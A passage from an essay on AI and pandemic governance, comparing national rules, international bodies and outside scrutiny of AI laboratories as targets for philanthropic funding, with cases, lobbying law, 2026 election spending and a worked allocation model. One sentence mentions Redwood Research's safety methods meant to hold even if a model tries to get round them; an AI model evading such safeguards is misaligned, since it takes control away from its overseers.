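The alternative is to begin with national rules and build a treaty out of them. The Biological Weapons Convention came about partly this way. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries, which made it easier to negotiate a ban over the next two years. Governments did this without a biological catastrophe forcing them to act. But a country could make the same commitment much more easily than others could check that it was keeping it, and the Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly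 continuing its own weapons programme.

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a version with more enforcement. An international organisation would check whether each country's AI regulation met a common standard. Countries that passed would refuse to import products made with AI from countries that failed, and might also refuse to sell them chips. Aviation works somewhat similarly. A United Nations agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and a country can bar planes from a state with poor supervision.

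An international AI standard could build on the overlapping laws of California, New York and the European Union, and on China's pre-launch checks. The main difficulty is that the American government opposes international regulation, and a standard without the United States would leave out most of the leading laboratories. In the meantime, national rules can reduce some risk by themselves, and enforcing them trains inspectors whom a treaty would later need.

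### Who gives the instructions

Delegates to the World Health Assembly vote as their governments tell them to. When the Assembly can't agree on how to share vaccines, the people who could change a country's position are therefore mostly in its health, trade and foreign ministries. Someone who builds relationships with WHO staff in Geneva may learn a lot about the negotiations but not change any votes.

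National governments also matter in the European Union, where their ministers must approve most laws along with the elected Parliament. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead of facing binding duties. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister. The three governments failed to remove the binding duties, but they came close enough to show that lobbying national governments can be an effective way to influence EU law.

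International staff and outside experts have some influence of their own. A secretariat can write the first draft, and small countries without specialists may accept much of it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also helped lead the drafting of the European code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office can choose which developer to question first without asking the EU's 27 governments. Such influence is greatest where states have already handed over some power, as EU members have, or where they haven't yet decided what they want.

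The eradication of smallpox is the best argument for international bodies, and it also shows how much they need national officials. In 1953 Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first director-general, proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease, but member states rejected it. Five years later Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a similar campaign and offered millions of doses of Soviet vaccine, and the World Health Assembly accepted. Someone else might have succeeded a few years later, since the vaccine was cheap and many countries had already eliminated smallpox. But the disease was then killing around two million people a year, so even a short delay would have meant many more deaths. In 1966 Chisholm's successor, Marcelino Candau, doubted that the campaign could work, but the Assembly approved more money for it by two votes. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in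 1977.

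## How funders might divide money among the three

Donors can influence governments, international bodies and AI laboratories only indirectly, by paying for research, people and publicity that might change their decisions.

### What money can buy

Donors who want to influence a national government mostly pay for people's time. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides a large share of the charitable money for AI safety. Most of its grant money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its grants have paid for think tanks to study how chips could enforce rules on their own use and how to stop thieves from copying a model. Donors can also place experts in government offices, campaign for bills or train officials. Training is cheap,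 and the Brazilian experiment with mayors suggests it can work when the change is easy to make.

Donors can pay outsiders to examine a laboratory, though they can't make it safer directly. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of tasks that testers use before a model's release to measure its skill at hacking and biological research. METR also depends on donations. This work has become expensive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It also reports $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

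International bodies accept private money too. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, note that the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion to the United Nations in 1997, when Congress was withholding US dues. In 2018 and 2019 the Gates Foundation gave the WHO $531 million, about 9 per cent of its budget and more than any government except that of the United States. Foundations also helped pay for the UN's advisory body on AI, so it could start work without waiting for member states to contribute.

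Harris and Deb want donors to go further and themselves set up an international AI institute that governments might later take over. It could start quickly and help countries write compatible rules. But Turner and Gates gave to organisations in which states already had votes and duties. A new institute would have no powers until governments gave it some, and its founders would have to persuade the same ministries that are delaying the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

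### What charities may spend on politics

An American charity that offers donors a tax deduction can't support or oppose a candidate, but it may lobby for or against particular laws, within limits. Under the clearest version of the rules, it can spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore put $250,000 into lobbying. The total is capped at $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million.

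Private foundations face a heavy tax if they pay for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that lobbies. Nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does advising an agency on its regulations. Donors can also give to a "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without limit but can't offer a tax deduction. Another option is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. British charities may campaign for a change in the law that serves their purpose, but they may not campaign for a party.

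These rules favour research and placements over campaigns, which may partly explain why much more charitable money goes into producing advice than into making politicians want to take it.

### What Coefficient Giving claims

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million.

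It drew up its list of successes itself, and most entries describe activity rather than results. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation it supports, has taught more than 4,500 people, some of whom now work at the United Nations and AISI. MATS, which matches new researchers with mentors, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. But people who apply to such programmes already want these careers, and many would have found another way in. The grants to Redwood and Epoch are more convincing. Redwood pioneered safety methods meant to work even if a model tries to get round them, and AISI now does similar research. Epoch collects the kind of data that companies have little commercial reason to publish.

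Coefficient Giving also says it can usually find grants for outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grant Good Ventures still makes. Good Ventures turns down some promising work, such as that of certain conservative groups, and a European campaign is more credible if it has European donors. Many organisations also want less than half their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar too.

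It's easy to count that second dollar twice. Suppose a project does *v* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outsider gives it $1, which releases $1 that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent on the marginal grant:

*gain = 2v − 1*

If the project is only as good as the marginal grant, *v* and the gain are both 1, so the match has achieved nothing. For a gain of 2 to 5, the project must be 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant. That is plausible for some projects, but outsiders can't check the estimate, and it comes from an organisation that wants to advise more donors.

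The claim is also from October 2025, and Good Ventures' marginal grant has probably become less valuable as spending has tripled. That would make other donors' options look better by comparison, even if the options themselves hadn't improved. But the extra money may have already paid for the best of those options. Coefficient Giving now says staff time is its main constraint, so a donor who can find and assess projects independently may add more than one who only gives money.

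### A parliamentary group for £38,000

A much smaller grant went to Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which two Cambridge students founded in 2017. All-party groups bring together MPs and peers who share an interest, but the groups have no formal powers. Sam Hilton, who ran this one from March 2019, says in his chapter of Cargill and John's collection that it raised £28,000 to hire staff and cost £38,000 over its first 13 months with staff. Its membership rose from 23 parliamentarians to 75.

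An MP gives up nothing by joining, so the growth in membership shows only mild interest. Hilton's main claim is that the group persuaded the House of Lords to set up a committee on risk assessment and planning in 2020. He notes that governments carry out about 40 per cent of select committees' recommendations, but ministers must have meant to do some of those things anyway. The Lords agreed to the committee during a pandemic, when somebody would surely have proposed an inquiry into how Britain prepares for disasters. The committee reported in December 2021. A year later the government published a resilience framework, which it had promised before the report came out.

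Even so, the group was cheap. If it raised the chance of the committee being set up by 10 percentage points, donors paid the equivalent of £380,000 for a year-long inquiry with power to call witnesses. Hilton also says the group achieved little in its first months, because Parliament was preoccupied with Brexit. A funder who judged it after six months would probably have closed it, but membership grew quickly after the 2019 election, and the pandemic gave the group a subject to work on.

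### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains experts in AI and biotechnology and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, and planned to add 35 in 2026. Placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon's job advertisement, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, describes a part-time programme that also gives people up to $100,000 each to help them move into AI policy. TechCongress announced 15 more technologists in congressional offices and committees in 2026 (*Where They're Serving*).

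Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts the stipend at $113,000 and lists $14.7 million in early grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It also counts over 150 placements, which seems higher than Horizon's own figures, so its numbers need checking. If the stipend is right, 35 fellows cost about $4 million a year before training and overheads.

Horizon says all its fellows find a placement and a large majority of alumni stay in policy. Like the MATS figure, this doesn't show what they would have done without the fellowship. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 90 per cent of fellows and half of those applicants were working in policy three years later, the programme would have added about 40 policy careers for every 100 fellows. The effect on risk would still depend on what those people did in their jobs.

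### Where 80,000 Hours would send people

80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, advises people who want to reduce AI risk on where to work in American government. It recommends starting in any job where they can learn how policy works and meet people, even one unrelated to AI. They should then choose the AI problem that worries them most, ask which policy would help with it, and look for the office that controls that policy or can influence whoever does. The guide also advises them to choose work that suits them and to be ready for "policy windows", the short periods when a crisis makes change possible. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11th attacks.

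The guide picks out five kinds of institution:

- the White House, which sets the agenda and can act within hours
- federal departments, especially Commerce and Defense
- Congress, where Senate offices usually matter more than House offices, committees more than individual members, and the majority party more than the minority
- large states, with California first
- think tanks and advocacy groups, whose influence is occasional and hard to predict

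This is sensible advice, but it ranks places mainly by their power. White House staff have to advance the president's policies whatever their own views, so someone worried about AI may achieve little there under a president who calls such worries a hoax. The advice on Congress also dates quickly. From January 2027 the majority's committee staff will work for Democrats, and a career Republican staffer can't easily switch. Building a network takes years, so the guide suggests that people who expect the crucial decisions within three to five years specialise in AI sooner, for instance as congressional staff, who can rise from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years.

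*Why More EAs Should Work in Government* suggests that at least 20 per cent of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, should enter government. Its reasons are that public budgets are much larger than charitable ones and that few effective altruists work where officials spend them. A reader replied that about 10 per cent already planned to work in government or policy, and another 14 per cent were undecided. Another pointed out that the argument omits which jobs these people should leave. Moving a good vaccine researcher into a junior government job, for example, could easily make things worse.

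One commenter gives a better reason to think government jobs are undervalued. A charity pays its staff to do good, so anyone else it hired would try to do good too. A civil servant's managers reward finishing paperwork on time and keeping ministers happy, so another recruit might never put effort into an unglamorous safety clause. Who gets the job could therefore matter more in government. But critics of these programmes fear officials like this, who pursue private goals that no manager asked for.

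### Who pays the experts

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through Horizon. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing, and would push for licensing rules that might protect the leading laboratories from competition. The concern about protecting laboratories had some basis, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

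Congress does need outside help, because its offices can rarely match industry salaries. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate. If charities stopped paying for experts, companies might supply more of them. Members of Congress can also ignore a fellow's advice. These points don't fully answer the objection, because a single donor has paid for many of the fellows, the think tanks they consult and the careers advice that led them to Congress. Publishing who pays for each fellow would help, as would finding donors who disagree with one another.

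Credit is as hard to assign as blame. Manifund, which lets chosen experts give away donors' money, is proud of the $143,000 it gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, is a former chief scientist of AISI and could probably have raised most of that money without Timaeus. Manifund's grant therefore probably deserves credit for only part of the $160 million, and its return was probably lower than the more than thousandfold that full credit would imply.

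The Effective Institutions Project tries to deal with this before giving. It asks whether a project would probably reach its fundraising target anyway, so it tends to favour newer and lesser-known groups. It also wants a clear account of how the money would change a particular institution's behaviour. That makes failure easier to recognise, but it will exclude some useful work with diffuse effects, such as training.

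Policy successes can also be reversed, as Biden's executive order on AI was, so funders should discount the benefits of anything a president can undo. But some of the value survives a reversal. The people who wrote Biden's framework for screening DNA orders learned how to write one, and the next administration replaced that framework with stricter testing of suppliers.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

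Technology donors spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly not to support AI regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife contributed $50 million.

Spending aimed at AI policy was more even. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, while Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First's donors include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so this was partly a fight between AI companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a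 nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races as of a week before the vote.

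Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost. Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff protested, so the victory may have lost the network more than it gained. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on a Republican candidate for governor who then supported state AI rules.

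One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than eight times what both networks spent, but the law keeps most charitable money out of elections. The bigger problem is that blocking a law is easier than passing one. Suppose a bill needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and has an independent 60 per cent chance with each. Its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Supporters who guarantee one approval raise that to 36 per cent, while opponents who guarantee one rejection reduce it to zero.

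Spending more on campaigns could also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* warned of this before the issue was prominent. The danger is now real, because Democrats have won an election partly by attacking technology companies. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, which gives both parties a reason to act. But Republicans may be less willing to act if donors mostly help Democrats.

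### Dividing $10 million

Imagine a donor with $10 million to spend on AI risk over the next year. It could go to a programme that places and supports officials in a national government, to an international body that drafts common safety standards, or to outsiders who examine laboratories. The sums below follow the same idea as the Effective Institutions Project's calculation for the Food and Drug Administration, with terms added for delay and for money from other donors:

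*benefit = E × p × (1 − d ÷ H) × log₂(1 + x ÷ M)*

E is the benefit, in arbitrary points, of doubling a lever's funding if everything goes well. *p* is the chance that the people who must agree do so (politicians for the first two options, companies for the third). The work takes *d* years to have an effect, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next H years, so the chance that the work is ready in time is 1 − d ÷ H, or zero if *d* is larger than H. M is the lever's existing yearly funding, and *x* is what the donor adds. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the money achieves as much as the last, so an extra dollar matters less where there is already more money.

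| | National programme | International body | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, benefit of doubling the money | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| *p*, chance of agreement | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| *d*, years to take effect | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| M, money already there | $10m | $10m | $60m |

All the inputs are invented except the $60 million, which is close to the yearly total of Coefficient Giving's latest grants to Redwood and Epoch. With H at ten years, giving the whole $10 million to the national programme yields 30 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1, or 6.3 points. The next table shows what each option would achieve with that amount, and which division would achieve the most.

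| | National | International | Scrutiny | Best division, in $ millions (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 6 / 0 / 4 |
| Dangerous AI within 5 years | 3.6 | 0 | 5.0 | 1 / 0 / 9 |
| Dangerous AI within 20 years | 7.7 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| National support 15% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| International support 40% | 6.3 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2 / 8 / 0 |
| Only $20m already in scrutiny | 6.3 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 0 / 0 / 10 |

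Scrutiny ranks above the national programme if H falls below about seven and a half years, or if the chance of national support falls below 27 per cent. It would also come first if other donors had put in less than about $53 million. The international body comes first if its own chance of support rises above 25 per cent, as it might if Washington and Beijing agreed to negotiate. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to be sure whether it is above or below its threshold.

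If a donor put everything into whichever option comes out slightly ahead, the starting inputs would yield 6.3 points, compared with 6.6 for the best split, so the choice hardly matters on average. It matters more if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the true chance of national support is equally likely to be 15 or 45 per cent. At 15 per cent, giving everything to the national programme would yield 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the split. At 45 per cent, it would yield 9.5, compared with 8.8.

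The calculation leaves out how long the benefits last. A national rule with an even chance of surviving the next election is worth about half as much as one certain to survive, which would be enough to rank scrutiny first. The calculation also treats the options as separate, though they often depend on each other. If METR finds a dangerous flaw, the company might do nothing on its own, but an official who understands the report may turn it into a rule.

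For pandemics, donors could replace the third option by funding outsiders to send test orders to DNA suppliers. National programmes would probably do better than in the AI example, because governments already run health services, license laboratories and fund much of the research.

### Rules for a funder

Donors should pay for preparation before there is a political opening. The national programme in the example takes three years to have an effect, but a crisis may hold politicians' attention for only a few weeks. Somebody who has already drafted the bill, tested it with both parties and got to know the committee's staff can use those weeks. Most such work will look wasted for years, as the work of Hilton's group did during Brexit, so a funder should decide in advance how long to wait.

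Funders should also keep some money in reserve for urgent opportunities. Longview, which advises large donors, runs a pooled fund that can respond to these within days. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Moving that fast leaves little time to look for hidden harms, so it is safer when funding a research institute than a political campaign.

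How long donors can reasonably study the question before acting depends on how soon they expect danger. Founders Pledge thought better research was worth delaying action by a few years. A three-year delay exposes the world to a total risk of about 0.3 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, but about 6 per cent if the annual risk is 2 per cent, which makes waiting much harder to defend.

Donors should put most of their money into one option if it is several times better than the rest and still leads after reasonable changes to the inputs. They should divide the money when the estimates overlap, as those for national officials and outside scrutiny do. They should fund international bodies mainly when states seem ready to agree, or when a small sum can keep a neglected secretariat working. Founders Pledge suggests small, well-run countries as another option, since they have fewer lobbyists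 and larger countries sometimes copy their policies. But a small country's law can't restrain laboratories abroad unless a larger country copies it.

Before giving, a donor should find out what others are about to fund, and look for work they can't or won't support. Right now that probably means conservative groups, governments outside Washington and London, and organisations that need a second donor to look independent. It's also worth writing down beforehand what a grant should change, by when, and how likely that change would be without it. Horizon could estimate that likelihood with only a yearly survey of the applicants it narrowly rejects.
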